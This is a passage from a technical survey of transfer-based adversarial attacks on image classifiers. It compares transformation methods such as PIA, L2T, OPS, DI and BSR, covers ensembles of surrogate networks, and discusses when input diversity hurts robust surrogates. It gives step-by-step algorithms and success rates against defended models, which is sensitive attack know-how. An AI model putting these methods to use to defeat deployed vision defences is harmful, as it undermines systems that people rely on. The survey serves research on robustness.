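Liang and colleagues' own method, the perspective-invariant attack (PIA) of August 2026, imitates a change of viewpoint. It moves the four corners of the image at random, by up to 30% of the width and height, and redraws the picture to fit. A point (u, v) moves to

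u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

Each corner supplies two equations, so four corners determine the eight unknowns h. The denominator creates the perspective. For example, the rule u′ = 1.5u / (0.5u + 1) keeps the ends of a line from 0 to 1 in place but moves its midpoint from 0.5 to 0.6. The left half expands and the right half shrinks, as if the right side had moved away from the viewer. If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are zero, parallel lines stay parallel and the transformation is called affine.

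Four independently chosen corners form a parallelogram only about once in 70,000 draws, so simpler transformations would almost never occur. PIA therefore chooses a type of transformation first, then averages the gradients of 20 copies. The table shows the average success of each type alone and of the mixture, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Transformation | Numbers chosen freely | Share in PIA's mixture (%) | Average success (%) |
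|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 10 | 73.6 |
| Shift and stretch | 4 | 20 | 75.2 |
| Affine | 6 | 30 | 76.9 |
| Full perspective | 8 | 40 | 80.7 |
| Mixture | 2 to 8 | 100 | 82.9 |

Setting h₃₁ and h₃₂ to zero in the full version lowered success from 80.7% to 77.0%, so perspective itself contributes. The argument for the mixture is less convincing because it counts only exact parallelograms, which a network would hardly distinguish from near-parallelograms. The mixture still scored 2.2 points higher than full perspective alone, but a mixture of mostly simpler transformations scored 80.3%.

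PIA beat DI, TI, DeCoWA, SIA and BSR on all four surrogates. It beat SID, a recent attack that resizes and pads the image at several scales and blends parts of it, by only 0.1 to 1.0 points. PIA is faster, taking 0.74 seconds per image compared with SID's 1.22. A version that takes about half its copies from each method reached 85.5% with ResNet-50, so the two seem to complement each other.

### Learned and random combinations

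Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning to Transform (L2T), chooses transformations separately for each image and step. It draws from ten categories, including rotation, dimming, padding, shuffling and mixing, with ten versions of each. At each step, L2T samples ten sequences of two transformations and averages the resulting gradients. It then makes the transformations that produced a high loss on the surrogate more likely at the next step.

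With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T averaged 90.0% over ten models, while a version that chose transformations at random averaged 52.4%, slightly worse than MI-FGSM with no transformation (54.3%). Some transformations in the pool are extreme, such as dividing the brightness by 1,024, so random choice may often ruin the copy. But learning may not avoid this, because L2T rewards a high loss, which a ruined copy can also produce, and adjusts its choices only ten times per image. Zhu and colleagues describe the random version only briefly, and it may also have used fewer copies or operations. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for the value of learning.

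OPS, from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, combines transformations with small random offsets to the adversarial image. In simplified form, it tries to

maximise E[J(T(x′ + n), y)]

where T is a random transformation and n a random offset. OPS does not learn which transformations to use. It picks them at random at each step, as Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, describe. It combines varied copies with averaging over nearby images, so its success fits both the model-augmentation and the smoothing explanations.

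### The benchmark's ranking

Wang and colleagues ran 19 transformation attacks on top of MI-FGSM, with one ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table below breaks down their results for the main attacks. The gradient counts come from the other studies discussed here, and the benchmark's settings may differ.

| Attack | Gradients per step | All 13 models (%) | Seven unseen standard models (%) | Five defences (%) |
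|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 1 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| DI | 1 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Dimming (SI) | 5 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Admix | 15 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| DEM | 5 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| SIA | 20 | 71.1 | 81.0 | 51.7 |
| BSR | 20 | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| DeCoWA | not listed | 74.4 | 81.8 | 60.5 |
| L2T | 10 to 225 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
| OPS | 200 | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

OPS leads in every column. The order of the others depends on the targets. DeCoWA narrowly beats BSR overall because it does better against the defences, while BSR does better against the unseen standard models. The gap between the two is widest on the transformer PiT, where BSR succeeds on 79.9% of images and DeCoWA on 63.9%.

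The overall average also penalises DeCoWA for fooling its own surrogate on only 92.6% of images, which is irrelevant to transfer.

Wang and colleagues complain that many papers compare new attacks with weak baselines. Their main example of a stronger baseline is DEM, an extension of DI that averages gradients over five copies of the image at different sizes. DI enlarges the image by at most 10%, whereas DEM uses sizes from 1.14 to 1.66 times the original. Of the 15 attacks listed after DEM, seven score lower and one ties with it. DEM scores within three points of SIA while using a quarter as many gradients.

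They also object that several papers compared transformation attacks with attacks that change only the gradient calculation, which are often weaker. But the best of those attacks scores 77.5% on the benchmark, more than any transformation attack except OPS.

### How much of the ranking is computation?

Simple shifts transfer almost as well as SIA and BSR when all three use the same number of gradients. In Liang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, DI reached 60.0% with one copy per step, while random shifts reached 73.6% with 20. SIA and BSR, also with 20 copies, reached 76.0% and 77.1%, so cutting up the image added only 2.4 to 3.5 points over shifting. The shifts were larger than DI's, so the extra copies may not explain the whole gain over DI.

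A discrepancy in the same paper also suggests that the number of copies matters a great deal. PIA added to MI-FGSM reaches 82.9% in the main comparison but 63.2% in a table of combined methods. The paper does not explain the difference, but using one copy instead of 20 for the second result would account for it.

The benefit of extra copies shrinks quickly. The following results are for L2T with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, averaged over ten models.

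| Sampled combinations per step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (%) | 75.7 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 92.6 |

L2T beats DI's 69.6% on the same models with one combination and reaches 84.6% with three, more than BSR's 83.0% with 20 copies. This suggests that varied combinations help by more than the extra computation alone would, but the comparison is fair only if each combination requires computing only one gradient. Liang and colleagues recorded a variable number of copies for L2T, up to 225 per step, perhaps because some operations produce several copies each.

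OPS's lead over L2T may also depend on the number of copies. In the benchmark, OPS leads by 11 points on seven unseen standard models. In Liang and colleagues' tests, where OPS used 200 copies and L2T up to 225, it led by less than three points on seven unseen models. L2T may have used far fewer copies in the benchmark, but the target models and step sizes also differed. Testing OPS with only 20 gradients per step would show how much of its performance comes from its design and how much from its computation.

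Guo and colleagues report that OPS takes less computation than earlier attacks and succeeds more often. In Liang and colleagues' timings, however, OPS took 6.3 seconds per image, which was faster than L2T (8.1 seconds) but slower than BSR (0.73 seconds).

Running more steps does not make up for using fewer copies. More steps make I-FGSM transfer worse, as Tao and colleagues also found. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 left BSR at about 84%, although it raised L2T from 89.4% to 94.7%.

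### What 46 augmentations add

Yun and colleagues searched much more widely than the designers of single attacks. They collected 46 augmentations not used in earlier transfer attacks, covering colour, deletion, filters, mixing, style, spatial changes and automatically chosen edits. They also included Admix and the standard combination of DI, TI and SI. They usually applied each augmentation to separate copies of the image and averaged all the gradients.

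Applying the augmentations one after another, rather than to separate copies, reduced average success from 88.9% to 26.1%. The surrogate recognised only 21.0% of the clean images transformed this way, compared with 82.4% for separate copies. Short sequences can still help, since L2T improved from 82.6% with one operation per copy to 90.0% with two.

Yun and colleagues tested all 128 combinations of seven augmentation options, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The set that transferred best included greyscale, blanked-out rectangles, sharpening, automatic edits, Admix and the standard combination, and left out only style transfer. Adding an augmentation usually improved transfer or left it unchanged, but sharpening and style transfer sometimes reduced it.

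The 48 options can be combined in about 280 trillion ways, so Yun and colleagues used a genetic search. It started with 20 random combinations, in which each option had a 55% chance of being included. The search favoured the combinations that transferred best, merged pairs of them and randomly added or removed options. After two generations, it selected a combination of 33 options.

| Attack | Normally trained targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
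|---|---|---|
| Best of four earlier attacks | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Winner of the exhaustive search | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Winner of the genetic search | 92.6 | 91.8 |

The 33 selected augmentations may not be the 33 best. A random starting combination contains about 26 options, and the largest of 20 such combinations would contain about 33, so the result supports using many kinds of transformation but is weak evidence about which ones matter. The search also scored combinations on models that Yun and colleagues later used as targets, which probably inflated the selected combination's results somewhat. That combination also led on CIFAR-10 networks that the search had not used.

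Colour changes worked surprisingly well. Added to DI, TI and SI, random changes of hue, contrast, saturation and brightness raised average success from 81.8% to 85.9%, and conversion to greyscale raised it slightly more. A greyscale copy is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, with positive weights, so the gradient passed back through it pushes all three colour values of a pixel in the same direction. This favours perturbations that change brightness, which may transfer better than those that depend on how one network uses colour. The exact weights made little difference as long as each was above 0.1, as we would expect from this explanation.

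Mixing in other images helps only when the original object remains visible. Admix adds the other picture at 20% strength and was part of both winning combinations. CutMix pastes a piece of another picture over up to half of the image, and adding it to the standard combination cut success from 81.8% to 54.0%. Similarly, fully repainting the image in another style reduced transfer in Yun and colleagues' tests, but an attack that mixes the original with a restyled version scores 73.0% on the benchmark, a point below BSR. The genetic search's winner did include CutMix and full repainting among its 33 options, but most of the other copies left the object recognisable.

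### Is resizing still better than rotation?

When Xie and colleagues introduced DI, they found that random resizing with padding worked better than rotating or flipping the image. BSR rotates blocks of the image and far outperforms DI, but it also shuffles the blocks and computes 20 times as many gradients, so its lead may not come from rotation.

Resizing does well compared with other transformations when the attacks use a similar number of gradients. With five copies, DEM, which only resizes and pads, matches or beats about half of the later attacks on the benchmark. With 20 copies, SID beat BSR on all four of Liang and colleagues' surrogates, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. SID also blends parts of the image, so resizing may not explain all of its advantage.

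Rotation can also help. In the PIA experiments, shifting and stretching the image reached 75.2%, while affine transformations, which can also rotate and slant it, reached 76.9%. None of these studies compares plain rotation with plain resizing using the same amount of compute, so Xie and colleagues' finding stands for a single change to the whole image. Their maximum enlargement of 10% looks too small, given how well DEM does with much larger sizes.

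## What do ensembles and transformations achieve together?

Ensembles and image transformations both keep a perturbation from overfitting to one network, and an attacker can combine them. In experiments that test both, the combination transfers better than either technique alone. Combining them also multiplies the computation, and each technique can improve transfer less when the other is already strong.

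### The combined algorithm

Suppose the attacker has N surrogates and makes K transformed copies of the image at each step. Li (2023), in *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models*, sets out a procedure of this kind, with random enlarging and shrinking as the transformation. In general form, one step runs as follows:

1. Draw K random transformations and apply each one to the current adversarial image.
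2. Run every surrogate on every copy.
3. For each copy, fuse the surrogates' outputs, usually by averaging their logits, and compute the loss.
4. Trace each loss back through the surrogates and the transformation to the original pixels, and average the K gradients.
5. Divide the average by the sum of its absolute values and add it to the running sum g, as in MI-FGSM.
6. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of g, then clip the image to the perturbation budget and the valid brightness range.

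With Tₖ for the k-th transformation and zᵢ for the logits of surrogate i, the gradient from stage 4 is

ḡ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇J((1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(Tₖ(x)), y)

With one surrogate and one untransformed copy, this is ordinary MI-FGSM. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) treats the copies like additional models, averaging the logits of five resized copies and computing a single loss from the result. This changes each copy's weight but not the number of gradients.

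The attack computes N × K gradients per step, so each image requires N × K times the number of steps. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) used four surrogates, 15 copies and ten steps, or 600 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM on one surrogate. Yang and colleagues timed plain averaging with 40 gradients per image at 5.4 minutes for 1,000 images. At that speed, 600 gradients per image would take about 80 minutes, and four surrogates with the 200 copies that OPS uses would take 18 hours.

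Combined attacks may also benefit from more steps, which further increases the computation they need. I-FGSM on one surrogate transfers worse as the number of steps grows. But when Xie and colleagues attacked ensembles with DI, success on unseen networks kept rising as they increased the number of steps from 15 to 31. However, the version with momentum gained nothing from the extra steps against adversarially trained networks.

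### Copies in the toy model

The toy model of averaging gave each surrogate's gradient a shared part with variance 1 and a private part with variance 9. To include transformations, split the private variance into 4 that stays the same on every copy of the image and 5 that changes independently from copy to copy. These numbers are again invented. Averaging over N surrogates and K copies leaves a variance of 1 + 4/N + 5/(NK), so

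cosine with an unseen model = 1 / √(10(1 + 4/N + 5/(NK)))

| Surrogates | 1 copy | 20 copies | No limit on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Transformations can't remove the persistent part. With one surrogate, even unlimited copies raise the cosine only to 0.14, and most of that gain comes from the first few copies. In this model, unlimited copies raise the cosine as much as multiplying the number of surrogates by 2.25 would. Additional surrogates reduce both the persistent private part and the private part that transformations reduce.

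For the same reason, adding surrogates helps more here than adding copies when computation is fixed. With 20 gradients per step, one surrogate with 20 copies reaches 0.14, four surrogates with five copies each reach 0.21, and 20 surrogates with one copy each reach 0.26. This assumes that the attacker has 20 unrelated surrogates, which is unrealistic, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

The model covers a single step, but momentum combines gradients across steps. DI draws a new transformed copy of the image at each step, so the running sum includes gradients from all the copies. Ten steps with one copy each therefore achieve part of what several copies per step would, without extra gradient computations.

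### One copy for all surrogates, or one each?

The attacker can run all the surrogates on the same transformed copy of the image or draw a separate copy for each surrogate. In the formulas of Xie and colleagues, all the surrogates share one copy. Both options need the same number of gradients, but none of the studies discussed here compares them.

In the toy model, the choice makes no difference because the copy-dependent parts of different surrogates are independent. In practice, some effects of a transformation are probably common to all networks. For example, a rotation that pushes part of the object out of the frame hides that part from every network. Averaging over surrogates can't cancel such an effect if they all receive the same copy.

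If this common effect adds a variance of 2, it contributes 2/K to the variance of the average with shared copies and 2/(NK) with separate ones. For four surrogates and one copy per step, the cosine with an unseen model is 0.14 with a shared copy and 0.16 with separate copies. With 20 copies per step, the two cosines differ by less than 0.01. Separate copies should therefore help mainly in attacks that use few copies per step, such as DI.

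DI gives another reason to expect this, because it leaves the image untransformed half the time. If the surrogates share one draw, they all receive the untransformed image in half the steps, but if four surrogates each have their own draw, that happens in only one step in 16.

### Six surrogates and a competition

The first experiments that combined the two techniques date from 2018 to 2023 and mainly targeted Inception networks and early defences.

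Xie and colleagues attacked six of seven networks at a time, with ε = 15, and tested the resulting images on the seventh. Four of the networks were normally trained and three were adversarially trained. The table compares these results with those from their attacks on a single normally trained surrogate, averaged over all pairs of surrogate and unseen target. All the attacks use momentum.

| Unseen targets | One surrogate (%) | One surrogate with DI (%) | Six surrogates (%) | Six surrogates with DI (%) |
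|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 41.4 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 78.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 10.7 | 18.5 | 21.6 | 42.8 |

On normally trained targets, DI with a single surrogate did as well as six surrogates without it, while using a sixth as many gradients. Combining DI with six surrogates added another 13 points. On adversarially trained targets, DI added only 8 points with one surrogate but 21 with six. The six-surrogate ensembles for those targets always included the other two adversarially trained networks, so some of the ensemble's advantage comes from those networks' resemblance to the target.

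DI slightly lowered the attack's average success on the surrogates themselves, from 96.8% to 92.1%. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest transforming the image at every step if the target is probably unlike any known network, and less often if the attack also has to fool known networks.

Xie and colleagues then tested the combination on defences from the NIPS 2017 competition, in which teams submitted attacks and defences. The winning attack was MI-FGSM on an ensemble of eight networks. They reran it for ten steps on 5,000 images, with ε drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and added DI with a probability of 0.4. They tested it on the three best defences and on three baseline networks from the organisers.

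| Target | Winning attack (%) | With DI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First-placed defence (a denoising network) | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Second-placed defence (random resizing and padding) | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Third-placed defence (JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming) | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Three baselines, average | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| All six, average | 66.4 | 73.0 |

The overall success rate was 73.0%, 6.6 points above the winner's. That margin understates the benefit because the three baselines were also among the eight surrogates. On the three defences the attacker had not used, average success rose from 35.7% to 51.4%, a gain of almost 16 points.

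The gain was largest against the defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, as the attack does, so the attack had in effect been optimised against that defence. Success against the third-placed defence still rose by 18 points, even though that defence uses different transformations. The denoising network was much harder to fool, and DI without momentum did slightly better against it, at 22.7%, than DI with momentum.

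### More copies or more models?

Li's tests separate the two effects more cleanly because none of the surrogates had adversarial training. The targets were three adversarially trained networks of the Inception family. MI-FGSM on a ResNet-101 fooled them on an average of 18.9% of images. Adding DI raised this to 26.7%, using four surrogates without DI raised it to 37.4%, and using four surrogates with DI raised it to 53.4%. The combined gain of 34.5 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 26.3.

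Four surrogates need four times as many gradients as one, though, so this doesn't show whether an attacker should use those gradients on more models or more copies. None of the studies discussed here set out to compare the two with equal computation. Their tables allow a rough comparison, since several attacks used five copies per step on one surrogate and others used one copy on each of four surrogates.

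The table shows average success on the same three targets in three studies. The figures for one surrogate are averages over the four possible surrogates. The number of gradients per step is in brackets.

| Type of copy | One surrogate, one copy (1) | One surrogate, five copies (5) | Four surrogates, one copy (4) | Four surrogates, five copies (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmed, in Li | 18.5 | 36.6 | 37.4 | 70.7 |
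| Dimmed, with DI, in *Admix* | 21.7 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 79.9 |
| Dimmed, with TI, in *Admix* | 25.0 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 84.5 |
| Resized, with TI, in Zou and colleagues | 60.3 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 90.0 |

(The first figure leaves out Inception-v3 as a surrogate, because its entries in Li's table look like misprints. One of them is 35.6%, where the *Admix* tests found 13.1%.)

In the first three rows, five copies on one surrogate and one copy on each of four surrogates do about equally well. In the last row, the four surrogates do better by more than 11 points. The basic attack in that row already resizes the image strongly and at random at every step, so extra copies probably cancel less, while new surrogates still add something different.

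The toy model predicts a clear lead for the four surrogates, with a cosine of 0.18 compared with 0.13. The near-tie in the first three rows may be partly because three of the four surrogates come from the Inception family and share quirks. If the parts specific to each surrogate had a correlation of about 0.4, the toy model would predict a tie.

Success rates for single surrogates vary widely around their average. With five dimmed copies in Li's tests, they ranged from 27.3% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate to 47.7% with Inception-ResNet-v2. The best surrogate beat the plain ensemble by ten points, but an attacker without access to the target cannot be sure which surrogate is best, and using an ensemble reduces the risk of choosing a poor one.

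Beyond the first few copies, adding models is better than adding more copies. With 15 copies on one surrogate, the Admix attack reached 44.6% on these targets. In the same study, five dimmed copies on each of four surrogates reached 70.7%. That takes 20 gradients per step instead of 15, but the extra computation is unlikely to explain the 26-point gain, since tripling the copies on one surrogate had added only about six points.

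### When each adds less

An improved transformation can help much less when the attacker has several surrogates. Zou and colleagues replaced DI's mild resizing with a much stronger version and combined each with TI. The stronger resizing raised average success on the three adversarially trained networks from 50.9% to 60.3% with one surrogate, but only from 81.8% to 83.0% with four.

This was not simply because success was already close to 100%. Averaging over five sizes instead of one brought the four-surrogate attack's success rate to 90.0%. Zou and colleagues then let each update move every pixel by the full ε instead of a tenth of it, and clipped the image to keep it within the budget. That raised success to 92.8% without computing more gradients.

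A better search can also remain useful when the attacker adds surrogates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) noted in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* that the momentum in MI-FGSM starts at zero, so the first few updates follow unsteady directions. Their attack first takes five exploratory steps, each ten times the normal size. It keeps the momentum from these steps, discards the changes to the image and then runs the usual ten steps.

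They combined this with DI, TI and dimming. On the same three adversarially trained networks, it raised average success from 66.4% to 74.2% with one surrogate and from 89.3% to 96.7% with four. The two gains were almost equal in percentage points, although the four-surrogate attack had much less room to improve. The method needs 50% more steps, which raises the four-surrogate attack from 200 to 300 gradients per image.

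The paper's headline average of 98.6% for this four-surrogate attack includes the surrogates themselves. Even the 96.7% figure is weak evidence about defended networks in general, because the same perturbations fooled two other adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-101 and a Swin transformer, on only 28.6% and 21.8% of images.

### Transformers as surrogates

The early studies used only convolutional surrogates. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used four vision transformers and tested the adversarial images on seven other transformers and seven convolutional networks, with ε = 16 and ten steps. The table shows results for plain averaging over the four surrogates, first with I-FGSM and then with one technique added at a time.

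| Attack on four transformers | Seven unseen transformers (%) | Seven convolutional networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 56.0 | 30.2 |
| With TI | 63.5 | 36.7 |
| With momentum | 72.3 | 57.9 |
| With DI | 74.7 | 58.3 |

DI almost doubled the success rate on convolutional networks and helped slightly more than momentum. It also improved every other way of combining the surrogates, raising AdaEA's success rate on the convolutional targets from 35.4% to 61.2% and SVRE's from 50.9% to 86.0%.

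ViT-EnsembleAttack varies the surrogates as well as combining them. It makes three random variants of each transformer by switching off some of its attention heads, rescaling its attention scores or mixing its internal features. (Attention is how a transformer weighs the patches of an image against each other.) Before the attack, an automatic search chooses the strength of each change that gives the best transfer to the other surrogates. The attack also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and triples the step size.

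With I-FGSM, this method reached 79.5% on the convolutional targets, and adding DI, which varies the image, raised that to 97.2%. Random changes inside a network are therefore not a full substitute for random changes to its input.

These comparisons are unfair to plain averaging, which uses less computation. ViT-EnsembleAttack needs six times as much computation during the attack, and its one-off search takes about 16 times as much as a complete run of the plain attack. Cao and colleagues also used a weak baseline. After ten steps, the plain ensemble attack still failed on more than a fifth of images against two of its own surrogates. Tripling the step size, which adds no computation, raised average success on convolutional networks from 48.1% to 65.5%. The random variants alone raised it to 78.8%, and the full method reached 88.3%.

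### Ensembles against transformations in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles and transformations in the same benchmark but did not include combinations of the two. Their results on the four vision transformers give the fairest comparison, because every surrogate was convolutional, so none of the attacks below had access to a transformer. The gradient counts for the transformation attacks again come from other studies.

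| Attack | Surrogates | Gradients per step | Average on four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 22.8 |
| DI | 1 | 1 | 40.5 |
| Dimming (SI) | 1 | 5 | 38.3 |
| Plain averaging | 4 | 4 | 54.4 |
| Resizing to five sizes (DEM) | 1 | 5 | 65.3 |
| Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) | 1 | 20 | 77.1 |
| OPS | 1 | 200 | 94.8 |

DI gets more than half of the ensemble's gain without extra gradients. Among attacks that compute four or five gradients per step, the ensemble beats dimming by 16 points but loses to DEM by 11. The choice of transformation therefore matters more here than whether the gradients come from several models or several copies of the image. BSR beats the ensemble by almost 23 points, but it computes five times as many gradients, and OPS computes 50 times as many.

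The ensemble might do better against transformers if its members were not all convolutional. But attacks made on a single ResNet-50 with strong image transformations also transferred well to transformers. This suggests that much of the usual limit on such attacks comes from their dependence on the exact form of the image, and not only from the network's design.

The tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues come closest to the combination that the benchmark leaves out. Without the exploratory steps, their attack used 20 gradients per step, the same number as BSR, from five copies on each of four convolutional surrogates. It fooled a ViT on 72.0% of images and a Swin transformer on 83.4%, while BSR with one surrogate reached 54.3% and 84.7% in the benchmark. The combination did much better on the ViT and about equally well on the Swin transformer, although it used older transformations. The surrogates,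 the images and possibly the versions of the targets differed, so this is only a hint that the combination is better. A proper test would run BSR with 20 copies on one surrogate, five on each of four and one on each of 20, with the same targets throughout.

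## When does more diversity fail to help?

Randomly resizing the image usually makes an attack transfer better, but it can make transfer worse if the surrogate is robust, meaning adversarially trained so that small perturbations change its output less. Varying the images and surrogates also helps less reliably when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

### The Scissors Effect

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used the same attack with two surrogates, a standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255. For each surrogate, they ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and raised the probability of applying DI from 0 to 1. Their version of DI shrinks the image to between 90% and 100% of its width, then pads it back to full size.

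| Target | Standard, no DI (%) | Standard, DI always on (%) | Robust, no DI (%) | Robust, DI always on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

As the DI probability rises, the success rate climbs steadily for the standard surrogate and falls steadily for the robust one. The robust surrogate is still better with DI on, but its lead shrinks from 32 points to 7.

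These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On images that the targets classified correctly before the attack, the robust surrogate lost between 6.1 points on Inception-v3 (95% interval 4.2 to 8.1) and 19.0 points on ConvNeXt (16.4 to 21.6) with DI. None of the eight intervals, four for each surrogate, includes zero. If the four targets are treated as a sample of possible targets, the robust surrogate lost an average of 12.1 points (7.2 to 16.9) and the standard one gained an average of 18.0 points (16.7 to 19.1).

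The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack's other settings. In a second test, with a different software library, Jiang and Chen added DI to ten attacks. DI lowered success for all ten with the robust surrogate and raised it for nine with the standard one, but most of the changes were small. For MI-FGSM against Swin, DI lowered success by 1.7 points with the robust surrogate, compared with 13.1 in the first test, and raised it by 0.2 points with the standard one, compared with 13.2. The libraries differ in their default step size, number of steps and image preprocessing. The ten attacks are so similar that they amount to only four or five independent tests.

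Other transformations did not always hurt the robust surrogate. In the same test, without DI, SIA reached 46.1% and Admix 44.3%, both above the 42.2% for plain MI-FGSM, while BSR was slightly below it at 41.2%.

### Resizing does most of the damage

DI both resizes and shifts the image. Jiang and Chen tested each operation alone on two standard and four robust surrogates, this time enlarging the image as the original DI does.

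| Transformation | Standard surrogates (%) | Robust surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 73.5 |
| Resizing only | 53.0 | 64.0 |
| Shifting only | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| Both | 60.2 | 61.5 |

On robust surrogates, resizing made attacks 9.7 points worse on average, while shifting made them only 2.3 points worse. Both transformations helped on standard surrogates, where shifting helped about twice as much as resizing.

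Blurring seems to be part of the problem. DI's resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. With bicubic interpolation, which blurs less than bilinear, DI lowered the robust surrogate's success by 5.1 points instead of 10.4. TI, which blurs the gradient directly, lowered it more than DI did, from 67.6% to 49.2% in one test against Swin.

Jiang and Chen explain the effect by treating the surrogate's gradient as a useful signal plus random noise. Averaging over transformed copies removes noise, but resizing also turns the signal away from its original direction. Let ρ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, c the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and k the factor by which DI multiplies the ratio of noise to signal. In a simplified model, the gradient's alignment with the useful direction is:

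- Without DI: √(ρ / (1 + ρ))
- With DI: c / √(1 + k/ρ)

DI therefore helps only if ρ is below (c² − k) / (1 − c²). With the invented values c = 0.9 and k = 0.1, this threshold is about 3.7. The standard ResNet-50 has a measured ρ of about 1, so its alignment rises from 0.71 to 0.86. The robust ResNet-50 has a ρ of about 37, and its alignment falls from 0.99 to 0.90 because there is almost no noise to remove and DI still changes the direction.

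Measurements on real networks partly support this. Averaging gradients over 20 transformed copies reduced the noise variance to between 4% and 52% of its original level on six standard surrogates. On eight of nine robust surrogates, the averaged gradient varied more than a single clean gradient, because the random transformations added variation of their own. The transformations also distorted the gradient by similar amounts in both groups, moving it by an average of 98% of its length for standard surrogates and 85% for robust ones.

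But the attack uses one copy per step, which has 20 times the variance of a 20-copy average. By this measure, DI would add noise on five of the six standard surrogates too, although momentum restores some of the averaging.

The ninth robust surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained against changes of up to 8/255, is harder to explain. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, so DI should help it, but its attacks did 6.6 points worse against Swin with DI. Jiang and Chen also used a version of the formula for random transformations to calculate thresholds for seven new surrogates. By these thresholds, DI should have harmed all seven, but it helped five. The signal-and-noise account describes the difference between the two groups reasonably well, but it can't yet predict what DI will do to a given network.

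### A test for switching DI off

A simpler test works better on ImageNet. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient on a clean image and on five copies with random changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, then averages the cosine similarities between the clean gradient and the other five. Jiang and Chen call this average local gradient consistency. If its mean over a batch is above 0.92, the attacker turns DI off. Otherwise, the attacker applies it with a probability of 0.8. The standard ResNet-50 scores about 0.64 and the robust one 0.98.

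Jiang and Chen fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking with seven new ImageNet surrogates. The test correctly predicted the direction of DI's effect for all seven, although one loss, of 0.8 points, was too small to distinguish from zero.

It failed elsewhere:

- **Strong adversarial training:** the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 scores only 0.80, so the test leaves DI on and weakens the attack.
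- **Decisions for single images:** choosing separately for each image, instead of once per surrogate, cost 7.4 points on ViT and 6.4 on ConvNeXt compared with always using DI.
- **CIFAR-10:** standard networks score between 0.87 and 0.94, on both sides of the threshold. The test turns DI off for two of the four, which costs one of them about three points against a standard target.
- **CIFAR-100:** the test was right for only three of seven surrogates.

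On CIFAR-100 there was little to predict, because DI changed success by only −0.1 to +1.5 points. Small images alone don't seem to explain this, since CIFAR-10 images are also 32 by 32 pixels, and there DI at its usual probability of 0.5 lowered the success of two robust surrogates by about four points each. The harm may also depend on the target. The CIFAR-100 targets were all robust, and on CIFAR-10, DI lowered one robust surrogate's success by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but not at all against a robust target.

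The attacker usually knows how the surrogate was trained, and that knowledge is as useful as the test. Across 27 combinations of surrogate and dataset, the test and the simple rule "no DI on robust surrogates" were each right 21 times. The test is therefore mainly useful for downloaded networks of unknown origin.

Jiang and Chen did not study ensembles, but in older tests by Xie and colleagues, DI helped ensembles that mixed normally and adversarially trained surrogates. An attacker could apply DI only to the normally trained surrogates, but none of the studies discussed here tests this.

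### Why a little robustness beats a lot

Robust surrogates transfer best when their adversarial training is weak. Jiang and Chen used 500 images to compare six versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in the size of the perturbations used in training.

| Training budget (out of 255) | Swin, no DI (%) | Swin, DI (%) | ViT, no DI (%) | ViT, DI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | 34.4 | 50.4 |
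| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | 78.8 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 62.6 | 52.9 |

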